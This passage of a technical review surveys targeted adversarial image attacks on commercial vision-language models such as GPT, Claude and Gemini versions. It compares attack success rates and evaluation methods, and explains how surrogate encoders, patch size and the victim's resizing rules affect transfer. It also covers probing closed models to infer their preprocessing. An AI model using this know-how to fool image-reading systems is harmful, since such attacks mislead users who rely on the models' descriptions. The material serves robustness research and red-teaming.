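Li and colleagues used keyword matching alongside the similarity scores. A count of matched keywords is easier to interpret than a similarity score of 0.5, but it still needs a cut-off, and the loosest one produces false positives. In tests by Zhao, Li and colleagues, AttackVLM's images succeeded on GPT-6 Astra at most 2 per cent of the time by similarity score, yet 13 or 14 per cent of the descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords, presumably because words for people and common settings fit many photographs. No description matched every keyword, so requiring all of them is the safer test of whether a description reflects the target's content.

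M-Attack-V2 succeeds less often than its headline rates suggest if a description must contain all the keywords to count. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, it succeeded with 97 per cent of images by similarity score, but only 48 per cent of the descriptions contained all the keywords. On GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 60 and 20 per cent.

Writing keywords by hand limits the size of a test. For a run with 1,000 pairs of source and target images, Zhao, Li and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write the keywords for the 900 targets that people had not labelled. On the 100 targets that people had labelled, the model's keywords and the human ones led to the same verdict in 87 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the cut-off.

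A third method is to ask the victim model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the picture shows a bus. Feature Tuning Mixup, another targeted attack, scored 27 per cent on GPT-4o by this method. The answer needs no judge, but the question names the target. A model that would never have mentioned a bus may agree that it sees one when asked, and it may also say yes while still recognising the dog. The test therefore needs a control in which the model is asked the same question about the unaltered image. Two attacks can't be ranked by comparing a rate of 27 per cent from yes-or-no questions with one of 87 per cent from similarity scores, because the model does a different task in each test.

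### How far to trust a single figure

Many of the published rates come from 100 pairs of images. If an attack succeeds on 60 of them, the usual approximation puts the 95 per cent margin of error at

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.096,

or about 10 percentage points either way. With 1,000 pairs it shrinks to 3 points. Two attacks tested on separate samples of 100 would need to differ by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The requirement is somewhat lower if both use the same pairs, as they usually do. On GPT-5, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 96 per cent for M-Attack, 92 for FOA-Attack, and 93 and 97 for the two versions of their own method. As they acknowledge, differences this small should not be used to rank the attacks.

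Chance should push small samples down as often as up, but in this literature they mostly come out high. As with M-Attack on GPT-4o, success rates fell when researchers moved to 1,000 images: from 60 to 53 per cent for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra, and from 69 to 61 per cent for PRAF-Attack on GPT-5.4. The clearest case is in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, which presents IAU-FOA, the successor to FOA-Attack. IAU-FOA averaged 85.5 per cent across six commercial models on 100 pairs and 75.0 per cent on 1,000. One might suspect that its developers had tuned it to the smaller set, since they chose its settings on samples of 100 pairs. But two rival attacks also scored 10 points higher on the small set, so the pairs themselves were probably easier. (Some of these papers may share a sample, in which case the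 pattern is weaker evidence than it looks.)

Sampling error can't explain the largest disagreements. AnyAttack scored 42 per cent on GPT-4o in Li and colleagues' tests and 0.9 per cent in those of Wang, Ma and colleagues. The second team used a stricter threshold, 0.5 instead of 0.3, but that can't fully explain the gap. If 42 per cent of the replies had scored at least 0.3, the average score would have been at least 0.126, and Wang, Ma and colleagues report an average of 0.044. The images in the two tests must have differed in quality, or something went wrong in one of the runs. One possible mistake is comparing images with the wrong targets, which would make any attack appear to fail. Zhao, Li and colleagues note that the code for SSA-CWA could cause this mistake because it reads files in alphabetical order, so they matched each image to the target it was made for. Nobody has shown that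 this happened with AnyAttack. But Zhao, Li and colleagues measured 22 per cent for AnyAttack on GPT-6 Astra, with 1,000 pairs and a threshold of 0.3, so a rate below 1 per cent on the much older GPT-4o is hard to believe.

The results on Claude Sonnet 4.6 conflict just as badly. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that M-Attack scored 9 per cent at the lenient threshold, but it scored 42.5 per cent at the strict one in the IAU-FOA study. The IAU-FOA study gave M-Attack five surrogates, two more than usual, which may have raised its score. However, Wang, Ma and colleagues used the usual three and got 44 per cent on a model they call Claude 4.6.

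This matters for the main claim of the paper that reported the low figure. Its attack, VISTA, covers parts of the source image with grey squares, asks a model about what remains, and concentrates its changes where covering the image affects the answers most. One version questions an open model, Qwen3-VL, and never queries the target model. The other questions the target model directly, using 121 queries per image. On GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, neither version clearly beats M-Attack. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, they scored 64 and 70 per cent, against 9 per cent for M-Attack. That advantage may be largely due to a weak baseline, because at a threshold of 0.5 the better version scored 31 per cent, less than M-Attack scored in the other two studies.

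The success rate reported for the same attack on the same model can vary even within one paper. Zhao, Li and colleagues report 76 per cent for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna in their main comparison, but 58 per cent in a test of different budgets. Both figures are for a budget of 16 and the same number of steps. Their 1,000-pair test gave 61 per cent. A lead of less than 10 or 15 points means little unless it holds up on a large sample.

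### M-Attack on successive models

The most useful comparisons keep the attack, the threshold and the number of images the same and change only the victim model. Three studies ran M-Attack on 1,000 pairs with a threshold of 0.5 and a budget of 16. The table combines their results, in per cent.

| Victim model | Jia and colleagues (2025) | Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) | IAU-FOA study (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
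| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 68.1 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.8 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 23.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 28.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 44.8 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 | – | 44.2 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 | – | 27.9 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | – | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.0 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 | 8.9 | – | – |
| Claude 4.6 | – | 44.2 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | 42.5 |
| Claude 4.7 | – | 52.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 53.5 |

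The columns agree fairly well where they overlap, which is reassuring, although Xiaojun Jia is an author of all three papers and the teams may have shared code.

Newer models do not consistently resist these attacks better than older ones. OpenAI's models became much harder to fool and Google's somewhat harder, but Anthropic's became far easier. M-Attack's success rate on Claude rose roughly ninefold between versions 3.5 and 4.7. Tests on one developer's models therefore can't show whether the problem is fading across the others.

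OpenAI's models seem to have become more resistant to M-Attack after GPT-5. At a threshold of 0.3, Zhao, Li and colleagues measured a success rate of 98 per cent on GPT-5, about the same as Li and colleagues had found on GPT-4o, and 40 per cent on GPT-6 Astra. They used GPT-4o as the judge for the older model and GPT-6.1 Sol for the newer one, so the criterion may have shifted a little. A stricter judge can't be the main cause, because M-Attack scored 85 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 95 per cent on Grok 4.7 with the same judge as GPT-6 Astra. The drop could come from a new vision encoder, from different processing of the image before it reaches the encoder, or from training on altered images, but the published tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

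### Newer attacks on newer models

A low success rate for M-Attack shows that a model resists that attack, but it is weaker evidence that the model resists attacks in general, as the later methods show.

PRAF-Attack keeps M-Attack's random crops but changes what the attacker matches. It first matches a coarse copy of the target image, made by shrinking the image to 56 pixels on a side and enlarging it again, then copies made at 112 and 224 pixels, so that the optimisation settles the overall layout before the detail. It also matches vectors from the encoders' intermediate layers, favouring layers whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient from the final embeddings. Within a layer, it ignores the 40 per cent of patches that match the target worst.

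With these changes, Wang, Ma and colleagues' PRAF-Attack reached a success rate of 61 per cent on GPT-5.4, compared with 23 per cent for M-Attack. Most of the gain came from the intermediate layers. In a test on 100 pairs, removing them cut the success rate from 69 to 36 per cent on GPT-5.4, but only from 94 to 90 per cent on the open model LLaVA-1.6. PRAF-Attack also used two more surrogates than M-Attack, which accounts for some of the difference between them.

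IAU-FOA gets a similar result with a different method. At each step it makes five copies of the altered image, ranging from a quarter to four times the original brightness, and changes the strength of red, green and blue separately in each. It then averages the gradients from the copies. The colour changes help as one part of this larger method, although Li and colleagues had found them a poor substitute for cropping. On 100 pairs, IAU-FOA's success rate on GPT-5.4 was 81 per cent with the colour changes and 50 per cent without. On 1,000 pairs, the full attack reached 67 per cent on GPT-5.4 and 70 per cent on GPT-5.5.

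Its developers tested five further models in August 2026, again with 1,000 pairs and a threshold of 0.5. IAU-FOA succeeded on 56, 60 and 61 per cent of images on GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, 76 per cent on Claude Opus 5 and 81 per cent on Gemini 3.7 Flash. M-Attack-V2 reached between 25 and 32 per cent on the three GPT models, 67 per cent on Claude and 55 per cent on Gemini. IAU-FOA improved most on the GPT models, where M-Attack-V2 was weakest, and the gap between the highest and lowest success rates across model families was about 25 points, compared with more than 40 for M-Attack-V2.

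In the October 2026 version of their paper, Zhao, Li and colleagues tested the most recent models. These rates are percentages at the lenient threshold of 0.3, so they aren't comparable with the ones just given.

| Victim model | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 60 | 28 | 53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 61 | 26 | 52 |
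| GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 76 | 32 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 97 | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95 | 98 | 87 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 95 | 72 | 88 |

The GPT models are again the hardest to fool, but are still fooled about half the time. When M-Attack-V2 also used DINOv2 and a small open VLM as surrogates, its success rates on the 100 pairs rose to 73 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 75 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol.

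Smaller changes to the image weaken the attack considerably. With a budget of 8, M-Attack-V2 scored 44 to 51 per cent on the three GPT-6 models, and with a budget of 4 it scored 20 per cent at most. Grok 4.7 was much more vulnerable, with scores of 98 per cent at a budget of 8 and 57 per cent at a budget of 4. Smaller changes are also harder to notice. Zhao, Li and colleagues asked participants to sort altered pictures from untouched ones, and the participants recognised 42 per cent of the altered pictures at a budget of 16 and 27 per cent at a budget of 8. They were looking for alterations, so a casual viewer would presumably notice fewer.

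### Whether larger models resist better

The effect of model size on these attacks is easier to test with open models, because companies don't publish the sizes of their commercial models and change many things at once in a new version. Wang, Ma and colleagues compared the versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 and 72 billion parameters and found almost no difference. M-Attack succeeded on 54 per cent of images with the smaller version and 52 per cent with the larger, and PRAF-Attack succeeded on 86 per cent with both.

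In the IAU-FOA study, M-Attack's success rate was above 60 per cent on the 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 but 44 per cent on the 78-billion-parameter version. IAU-FOA's success rate was nearly the same on both, at 87 per cent on the larger one. The larger version's extra resistance was therefore specific to M-Attack, the weaker attack, and may have come from its vision encoder, which can also differ between versions.

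A tenfold larger language model thus seems to offer little or no protection against misdescription. By contrast, UltraBreak's jailbreak images generally transferred less well to larger models. Size may help a model decide what to do with a request, but it can't help the model recognize a dog if the vectors from the vision encoder already resemble those of a bus.

### Whether reasoning helps

M-Attack succeeded on 94 per cent of images against o1, and M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98 per cent against o3, a later OpenAI model that can zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons. Because the attacks differ, the higher figure doesn't mean that o3 is more vulnerable. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured a 67 per cent success rate for the original M-Attack against o3.

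Zhao, Li and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning by varying how much a single model, GPT-5, reasoned before answering. At low, medium and high effort, M-Attack succeeded on 98, 96 and 93 per cent of images, and M-Attack-V2 on 100, 96 and 99 per cent. The share of descriptions that matched at least a quarter of the keywords fell from 89 to 80 per cent for M-Attack and from 92 to 88 per cent for M-Attack-V2. More reasoning may therefore make the model very slightly more resistant, but on 100 image pairs these changes are within the margin of error.

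The version of VISTA that never queries the target model scored 64 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended thinking and 60 per cent with it. Li and colleagues had found a similarly small difference, two points, on Claude 3.7.

The replies from o3 don't entirely fit Li and colleagues' suggestion that the models reason only in text. In an example from Zhao, Li and colleagues, o3 treated the centre of the picture as uncertain, enlarged it, and still gave an answer close to the target image's content. Enlarging a region doesn't help much if it carries the same altered pixels and goes through the same encoder. M-Attack's random crops may even make the attack more likely to survive enlargement, since the optimisation favours changes that still work when a model sees only part of the picture.

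A model that notices something odd could at least warn the user, but similarity scores would miss the warning. A reply that describes a bus and adds that the image looks manipulated can still count as a full success for the attack. The GPT-6 results also don't rule out that reasoning could matter more than it has so far, because Zhao, Li and colleagues ran all three models at low effort.

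## Patch size, encoder size and resolution of the surrogate

An attack's success also depends on which surrogate encoders the attacker uses to build the images. In one test against Claude 3.7, the same method succeeded on 5 to 70 per cent of images, depending on the pair of surrogates. The pairs differed in patch size, number of parameters and training data, so it takes some care to tell which of these affected the success rate.

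### The patch grid

The patch size fixes how many pieces an encoder makes of a 224-pixel image, and how much each piece contains.

| Patch size | Patches per side | Patches in total | Colour values per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7 | 49 | 3,072 |
| 16 | 14 | 196 | 768 |
| 14 | 16 | 256 | 588 |

The encoder divides every input into patches on the same fixed grid. Moving a crop four pixels to the right therefore replaces a four-pixel-wide strip of each patch, which is an eighth of a 32-pixel patch and more than a quarter of a 14-pixel one. The remaining pixels also shift within the patch, and the encoder's first layer has a separate weight for each position, so every patch vector changes. M-Attack's crops also vary in size. A square crop that covers half the image's area has to be enlarged 1.4 times to fill the encoder's input, so a 32-pixel patch then spans only about 23 pixels of the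 original's width.

Zhao, Li and colleagues trace M-Attack's nearly unrelated gradients to this sensitivity. In their measurements, shifting a 200-pixel-wide crop sideways by about 22 pixels lowers the similarity between gradients to below 0.1. The gradients also have sharp peaks at a few pixels, so two similar patterns can look unrelated if their peaks are slightly offset.

M-Attack-V2's remedy, averaging the gradients of K crops before each step, is meant to keep the direction that all crops share and shrink the part specific to each crop. Let σ² be the average squared length of the crop-specific part, and ρ the average correlation between these parts for two different crops. Zhao, Li and colleagues show that the variance of the averaged gradient is at most

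σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) ρσ².

The two terms come from counting pairs of crops. Squaring an average of K gradients produces K² products, each divided by K². In K of these products a crop is paired with itself and contributes σ². In the other K(K − 1) it is paired with a different crop and contributes at most ρσ². If the crop-specific parts are uncorrelated, ten crops cut the variance to a tenth and the typical length of the noise to about a third. If their correlation is 0.1, the bound is 0.19σ² for ten crops and still 0.11σ² for a hundred.

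Independently drawn crops are uncorrelated on average as long as the target is fixed. But all the crops in one step share the same view of the target, and if that view is unrepresentative, averaging more crops won't correct it. To address this, M-Attack-V2 replaces M-Attack's harsh crops of the target with mild ones that keep at least 90 per cent of the area, and adds two similar photographs from a public collection as extra targets. Zhao, Li and colleagues argue that this keeps the target embedding from drifting, but they compare only upper limits on the drift, which doesn't prove that the drift itself is smaller.

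The experiments are better evidence. Without crop averaging, success fell from 68 to 57 per cent on GPT-6 Astra and from 58 to 44 per cent on GPT-6 Luna. When the new treatment of the target was also removed, it fell to 49 and 32 per cent. Using 40 crops instead of 5 raised the rate on GPT-6 Astra from 62 to 70 per cent, but with 100 images that difference could be chance. The extra computation is modest. Wang, Ma and colleagues measured 140 seconds per image for M-Attack-V2 and 105 for M-Attack.

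### Ten encoders compared

To choose surrogates, Zhao, Li and colleagues computed images on each of ten encoders and measured how well they transferred to the other nine. They used 1,000 images and left out both of the improvements just described. The scores appear to be cosine similarities between the altered image and the target. Six of the encoders are CLIP models, three trained by OpenAI and three trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images. The other four are three DINOv2 models and the vision encoder of BLIP-2.

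The paper's averages are slightly unfair, because each surrogate is left out of its own average and some encoders are much harder to attack than others. The last column of the table corrects for this by averaging only over the seven encoders outside the surrogate's group of three.

| Surrogate | Average over the nine others | Average over the seven outside its group |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
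| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| LAION ViT-B/32 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| LAION ViT-B/16 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| LAION "ViT-L/14" | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| DINOv2 small | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| DINOv2 base | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| DINOv2 large | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.32 | – |

Bigger surrogates did not transfer better in general. Among OpenAI's encoders, the large one did worst, but it also has the smallest patches, so either its size or its patch size could be responsible. The DINOv2 encoders all use 14-pixel patches, so patch size can't explain the differences between them. The large encoder again did worst, although correcting the averages shrinks its deficit. Among the LAION encoders, the largest did as well as the others or slightly better.

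The size of that last encoder is unclear. The transfer table labels it L/14, but the paper's list of models has no LAION ViT-L/14. It does have two bigger LAION encoders with 14-pixel patches, ViT-H/14 and ViT-bigG/14. The table is supposed to highlight the encoders chosen for the final attack, which include the G/14, so the L/14 row may really be the G/14. If so, an encoder with about twenty times the parameters of a base model gained only 0.02. Wang, Ma and colleagues list a third encoder, ViT-g/14, as the large surrogate in M-Attack-V2.

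Training data seems to matter at least as much as size. At each nominal size, images built on the LAION encoder transferred better than those built on OpenAI's. The gap was widest for the pair labelled L/14, though those two encoders may differ in size.

#### Where patch size matters

Some encoders give higher similarities than others to any two photographs, so comparing surrogates on the same victim encoder shows the effect of patch size more clearly. On OpenAI's ViT-B/32, images from the LAION ViT-B/32 scored 0.58, and those from the best surrogate with smaller patches scored 0.39. On the LAION ViT-B/32, images from OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored 0.49, and those from the best surrogate with smaller patches scored 0.34. An attack on an encoder with 32-pixel patches therefore works much better when the surrogate has them too.

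The same is not true of 16-pixel patches. On OpenAI's ViT-B/16, images from the LAION ViT-B/16 scored 0.57, and those from the two ViT-B/32 encoders scored 0.55 and 0.53. On the LAION ViT-B/16, the best surrogate was the LAION ViT-B/32. So images transfer well from encoders with large patches to encoders with smaller ones, but poorly in the other direction.

The encoder's first layer may explain this, though none of these studies tests the idea. In a base encoder, this layer turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers. A 16-pixel patch holds exactly 768 colour values, so the layer need not lose any information. A 32-pixel patch holds 3,072, so at least three quarters of the independent ways of changing the patch have no effect on the vector. Much of an attack computed with small patches may therefore consist of changes that do not affect a ViT-B/32. The gradient of a ViT-B/32 contains only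 changes that do affect it, and these will normally affect an encoder with smaller patches too.

Equal patch size is not enough for transfer. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and the DINOv2 encoders all have 14-pixel patches, yet images built on the ViT-L/14 scored only 0.10 to 0.13 on the DINOv2 encoders. Images built on one DINOv2 encoder usually scored much higher on another, but those from the large encoder scored only 0.12 on the small one, compared with 0.38 in the other direction. The CLIP encoders show no such asymmetry between small and large.

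#### Encoder families

Other studies also find that similarity between encoders matters more than size. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports a success rate of 55 per cent with CLIP ViT-L/14, which has the same architecture as the victim's encoder, compared with 37 per cent for ViT-B/16 and 34 per cent for SigLIP. CLIP ViT-L/14 is a large encoder, but it probably did best because it closely matches the victim's.

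*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares versions of LLaVA that use different encoders, all trained to withstand altered images. Untargeted attacks transferred well between encoders of the same family but poorly between families, even though every version used the same language model.

Adversarial images computed on a small surrogate can also fool a much larger encoder. In a preliminary test, *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of shopping agents, computed images on CLIP ViT-L/14 and tried them on other encoders. They succeeded 82 per cent of the time on ViT-L/14 itself, 52 per cent on EVA-CLIP-8B, 45 per cent on a SigLIP encoder and 39 per cent on InternViT-6B. EVA-CLIP-8B was the easiest of the other three to fool, although it is the largest, with some 25 times as many parameters as the surrogate. It is also a CLIP model, which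 again suggests that model family affects transfer. The paper rounds these figures and treats them as indicative only.

### Surrogates for particular victims

Similarity between embeddings is only a proxy for attack success, so Zhao, Li and colleagues also ran their attack with pairs of encoders that share a patch size and counted successes on commercial models. The table gives the success rates in per cent for 100 images, using the lenient threshold of 0.3.

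| Pair of surrogates | Patch size | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 base and small | 14 | 91 | 5 | 81 |
| CLIP G/14 and L/14 | 14 | 94 | 6 | 92 |
| Two CLIP ViT-B/16 | 16 | 96 | 16 | 91 |
| Two CLIP ViT-B/32 | 32 | 79 | 70 | 59 |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison, because their encoders are almost the same size and each pair combines one trained by OpenAI with one trained on LAION. Changing the patch size from 16 to 32 raised the rate on Claude from 16 to 70 per cent and lowered it on GPT-4o and Gemini. Encoder size can't explain Claude's results, because the very large patch-14 CLIP encoders and the much smaller DINOv2 ones did equally badly against Claude.

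In the earlier M-Attack test, Li and colleagues left out one of three encoders at a time and attacked slightly older models. Their results are consistent with this pattern.

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95 | 78 | 26 |
| Without ViT-B/32 | 91 | 81 | 3 |
| Without ViT-B/16 | 85 | 76 | 17 |
| Without ViT-g/14 | 66 | 39 | 17 |

Attacks on Claude depended most on the encoder with the largest patches, while attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini depended most on ViT-g/14, which has the smallest. Li and colleagues conclude that Claude gives priority to consistent overall content, while GPT-4o and Gemini respond more to detail. For GPT-4o and Gemini, this test alone doesn't establish that patch size is the reason, because ViT-g/14 is also by far the largest of the three encoders and was trained on different data. The later test with pairs makes encoder size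 a less likely reason, since two base encoders with 16-pixel patches worked as well against these two models as the larger encoders did.

Zhao, Li and colleagues then added two encoders with smaller patches to the patch-32 pair. Across six such mixtures, success was 97 to 99 per cent on GPT-4o, 90 to 97 on Gemini and 59 to 73 on Claude. The additions brought success rates back up on GPT-4o and Gemini but made no clear difference on Claude, where the pair alone had reached 70 per cent. M-Attack-V2 uses one of these mixtures, which has two patch-32 encoders to M-Attack's one. Part of its lead over M-Attack on Claude 3.7 therefore probably comes from the second patch-32 encoder rather than from better gradients.

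The choice of mixture also relied on results from these three commercial models. An attacker without access to the victim model could not have chosen it this way, so the rates on those models slightly overstate pure transfer. The later tests on GPT-6 and other recent models don't have this problem.

### Inferring the victim's patch size

Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) tested patch sizes more directly in *Steal the Patch Size*, and their results suggest that Claude's encoder uses a patch size other than the 32 pixels one might infer from the results above.

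Hu and colleagues showed each model a grid of six by six coloured squares and asked how many squares it had per side. If the squares' width is a multiple of the patch size, every border falls between two patches, and each patch contains a single colour. The patch vectors then hold little direct evidence of borders, and the model should count less accurately. They tried many widths and inferred the patch size from regular drops in accuracy. The method gave 16 for the open model Qwen3-VL and 14 for Qwen2.5-VL, which anyone can compare with the published configurations.

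With Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5, accuracy dropped at widths of 28, 42, 56, 70 and 84 pixels, which implies patches of 14 pixels and an input kept at roughly its original scale. GPT-4o showed no regular drops at first, as expected if it resizes every image to a fixed size, because the squares then rarely line up with the patches. Hu and colleagues then placed the grid in the corner of a larger black canvas, so that the canvas size controlled the scaling. On a canvas 448 pixels wide, the drops came every 14 pixels, so the resized image had to be 448/14 = 32 patches wide.

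Several combinations fit that ratio, such as 448 pixels with 14-pixel patches or 512 with 16. To choose between them, Hu and colleagues resized test images to each candidate size and checked how often GPT-4o still gave the answer it gave for the original. An image already at the right size isn't resized again, so the answer should change less. GPT-4o kept its original answer clearly more often at 512 pixels than at any other size, which implies 16-pixel patches.

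If these inferences are right, Claude 3.7 was most vulnerable to surrogates with patches more than twice as wide as its own, and surrogates with its own patch size hardly worked. GPT-4o's patches would cover even smaller squares of the attacker's image. It would enlarge a 224-pixel image to 512 pixels and divide it into 1,024 patches, each covering a square 7 pixels wide in the original.

Success with a patch-32 surrogate is poor evidence that the victim uses patch 32, because images from patch-32 encoders also transferred well to patch-16 encoders in the ten-encoder comparison. It remains unclear why images built on encoders with smaller patches failed on Claude. Its encoder may respond mainly to coarse structure because of how Anthropic trained it, or processing before the encoder may remove fine detail. Outsiders can't check either explanation, and the patch size of Claude's encoder has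 only been inferred indirectly.

The weakness may also be specific to older versions of Claude. M-Attack has only one patch-32 encoder, yet it works well on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested pairs only on the older models, so it is unclear whether patch size matters as much for the new ones.

### How the victim resizes the image

A commercial model may resize an image or divide it into tiles before encoding it, and the rules are usually secret. Resizing can destroy an attack. Suppose the model halves an image's width by averaging each pair of neighbouring pixels. If the attacker raised one pixel in a pair by 16 and lowered the other by 16, their average stays the same and the change disappears.

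Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, show that resizing in real software can completely erase some changes to an image. Common resizing programs store their weights as whole numbers, so before the final rounding a resize is a linear map on whole numbers. Any such program that shrinks an image maps some nonzero changes to zero. They used these changes to make pairs of images that call for different answers to the same question but reach the model as identical data. Their method could construct such pairs for 17 of the 20 resizing configurations they examined. These pairs are built for the purpose, and an ordinary adversarial change would lose only part of its effect.

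An attack's success can depend mostly on the size of the image. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports jailbreak images that succeeded on 92 per cent of requests with Qwen-VL. Shrinking the images to nine tenths of their size reduced the rate to 10 per cent, while adding mild random noise left it at 91 per cent. M-Attack's random crops should make its images less sensitive to resizing, because they also rescale the image at every step.

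An attacker who knows the victim's rules can include them in the optimisation. Hu and colleagues did this with the rules they had inferred for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. They also tried to make each image work on one model and fail on the other, by minimising

Σᵢ [ ℓᵢ(π_A(x′)) − 0.5 ℓᵢ(π_B(x′)) ].

Here ℓᵢ is the attack's loss on surrogate i, after random crops and similar changes, and π_A and π_B are the resizing steps of the intended victim and the other model. The table gives success rates in per cent on 1,000 images with a budget of 8.

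| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the victims' resizing rules | 78.5 | 13.5 |
| Aimed at GPT-4o | 86.5 | 4.5 |
| Aimed at Claude 3.7 | 62.5 | 18.5 |

Knowing the rules raised success on the intended victim by 8 and 5 points. Hu and colleagues did not test the first term of the objective alone, but the second term only rewards failure on other models, so it is unlikely to account for the gains. The attack aimed at Claude still worked far better on GPT-4o than on Claude, so resizing explains only a small part of the difference between them. All three surrogates were large encoders of types that normally have 14-pixel patches, and the low success rates on Claude agree with the earlier results for such surrogates.

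An attacker has to query the model to learn the rules, so the attack no longer relies on transfer alone. Hu and colleagues estimate that a small version of their probe would cost $10 to $50 per model.

### The resolution of the surrogate

Most public encoders used as surrogates take images 224 or 336 pixels wide, while photographs and screenshots are often over 1,000. The simplest solution is to shrink the picture for the surrogate and carry the gradient back to the full-size image. But when a 1,024-pixel image shrinks to 224, each new pixel blends about 21 old ones, which receive almost the same gradient, so the resulting changes are coarse. A victim model that processes the picture in full-resolution tiles receives these changes at a much larger scale than the surrogate did.

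*MIRAGE* (2026) describes a way round this. The system alters photographs so that the moderation filters of AI image editors wrongly reject them, which protects the people shown from malicious edits. It gives each surrogate both the whole picture, shrunk to fit, and random crops at full resolution. With a budget of 8, using both views raised the share of protected pictures on Grok from 17 to 75 per cent. The system aims for a rejection rather than a particular description, but the same problem arises in any attack on a large image. It does not arise in tests on 224-pixel images, such as M-Attack's.

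In PRAF-Attack, Wang, Ma and colleagues instead varied the resolution of the target, moving in three stages from a coarse copy to the full image. In the coarsest copy, every block of four by four pixels has a single colour. They reason that fine detail at the start can trap the optimisation in patterns peculiar to the surrogates.

Removing the coarse stages lowered average success on five models from 81.4 to 77.6 per cent. Success fell by one point on GPT-5.4 and LLaVA-1.6, four on Qwen2.5-VL, six on Gemini 3.1 and seven on Claude 4.6. With 100 images, none of these differences is convincing alone, but success fell on all five models. Three stages worked better than one, two, four or five. Reducing and enlarging the target with smoother methods, which blur the blocks, worked less well, so removing detail alone doesn't explain the benefit. The full attack is still less effective on targets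 full of dense text, where the fine detail carries the content, especially if the source image has strong textures.

In all these stages the encoders still receive 224-pixel images, so the experiment doesn't show whether a surrogate with a higher input resolution would transfer better. This would be easy to test directly with OpenAI's 224-pixel and 336-pixel versions of CLIP ViT-L/14, which have the same patch size and almost the same number of parameters but divide an image into 256 and 576 patches. None of the studies described here compares the two as surrogates.

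## Vision encoders alone or whole vision-language models as surrogates

The surrogates in the previous section were vision encoders without a language model. Whole VLMs have mostly done worse as surrogates, but attackers have usually used them for other aims, such as jailbreaks, which may explain part of the difference.

### What each attack computes

With an encoder-only surrogate, the attacker matches embeddings, as before, and no question or answer appears in the loss. With an end-to-end surrogate, a whole VLM, the attacker picks a text r that the model should produce in reply to a question q, and minimises

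−Σₖ log p( rₖ | q, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁, x′ ),

where rₖ is the k-th token of the text. At each position the model receives the correct earlier tokens, so the loss depends on how much probability it gives to the correct next one.

| | Encoder-only surrogate | End-to-end surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| The loss measures | similarity of two embeddings | probability of a chosen text |
| The gradient crosses | the vision encoder | the language model, projector and vision encoder |
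| Example | CLIP ViT-L/14, 304 million parameters | LLaVA with the same encoder, about 13.3 billion parameters |
| The attacker can aim for | the content of another picture | any text the attacker can write down |

The end-to-end attack takes much more compute. Zhao, Li and colleagues measured 22 seconds per image for M-Attack on one consumer graphics card, processing 32 images at a time. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) allowed up to 12 hours on a data-centre card to compute one image through LLaVA. The language model accounts for only part of that gap, because they also optimised the image over 52,000 instructions so that it would work whatever the user asked, and an encoder attack doesn't involve instructions.

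### How a text loss can fit one model

The chain rule shows where an end-to-end attack can become specific to its surrogate. Let v be all the patch vectors from the encoder, joined into one long list, and let J be the matrix that gives the response of each entry of v to each colour value. For either loss L, the gradient at the pixels is

∇L = Jᵀg, where g = ∂L/∂v.

J depends only on the encoder. In an encoder attack, g also comes from the encoder, and descending it moves the image's embedding towards the target's. In an end-to-end attack, the projector and language model determine g, which shows how to change the patch vectors to make this particular VLM more likely to write the chosen text.

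Suppose a second VLM uses the same frozen encoder, and the gradient of its loss with respect to the patch vectors is g₂. A small change to v in the direction of −g lowers the second model's loss in proportion to the cosine similarity of g and g₂. For ViT-L/14, v has 256 × 1,024 = 262,144 entries, and two unrelated directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√262,144 ≈ 0.002. Two VLMs with identical encoders could therefore have almost no weaknesses in common.

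Real VLMs are related because they learn similar tasks, and jailbreak images partly transferred between near-copies of one Prismatic model. But an end-to-end loss on a single VLM does not favour image changes that also affect other projectors and language models. An attack on the encoder alone can also overfit, but only to that encoder.

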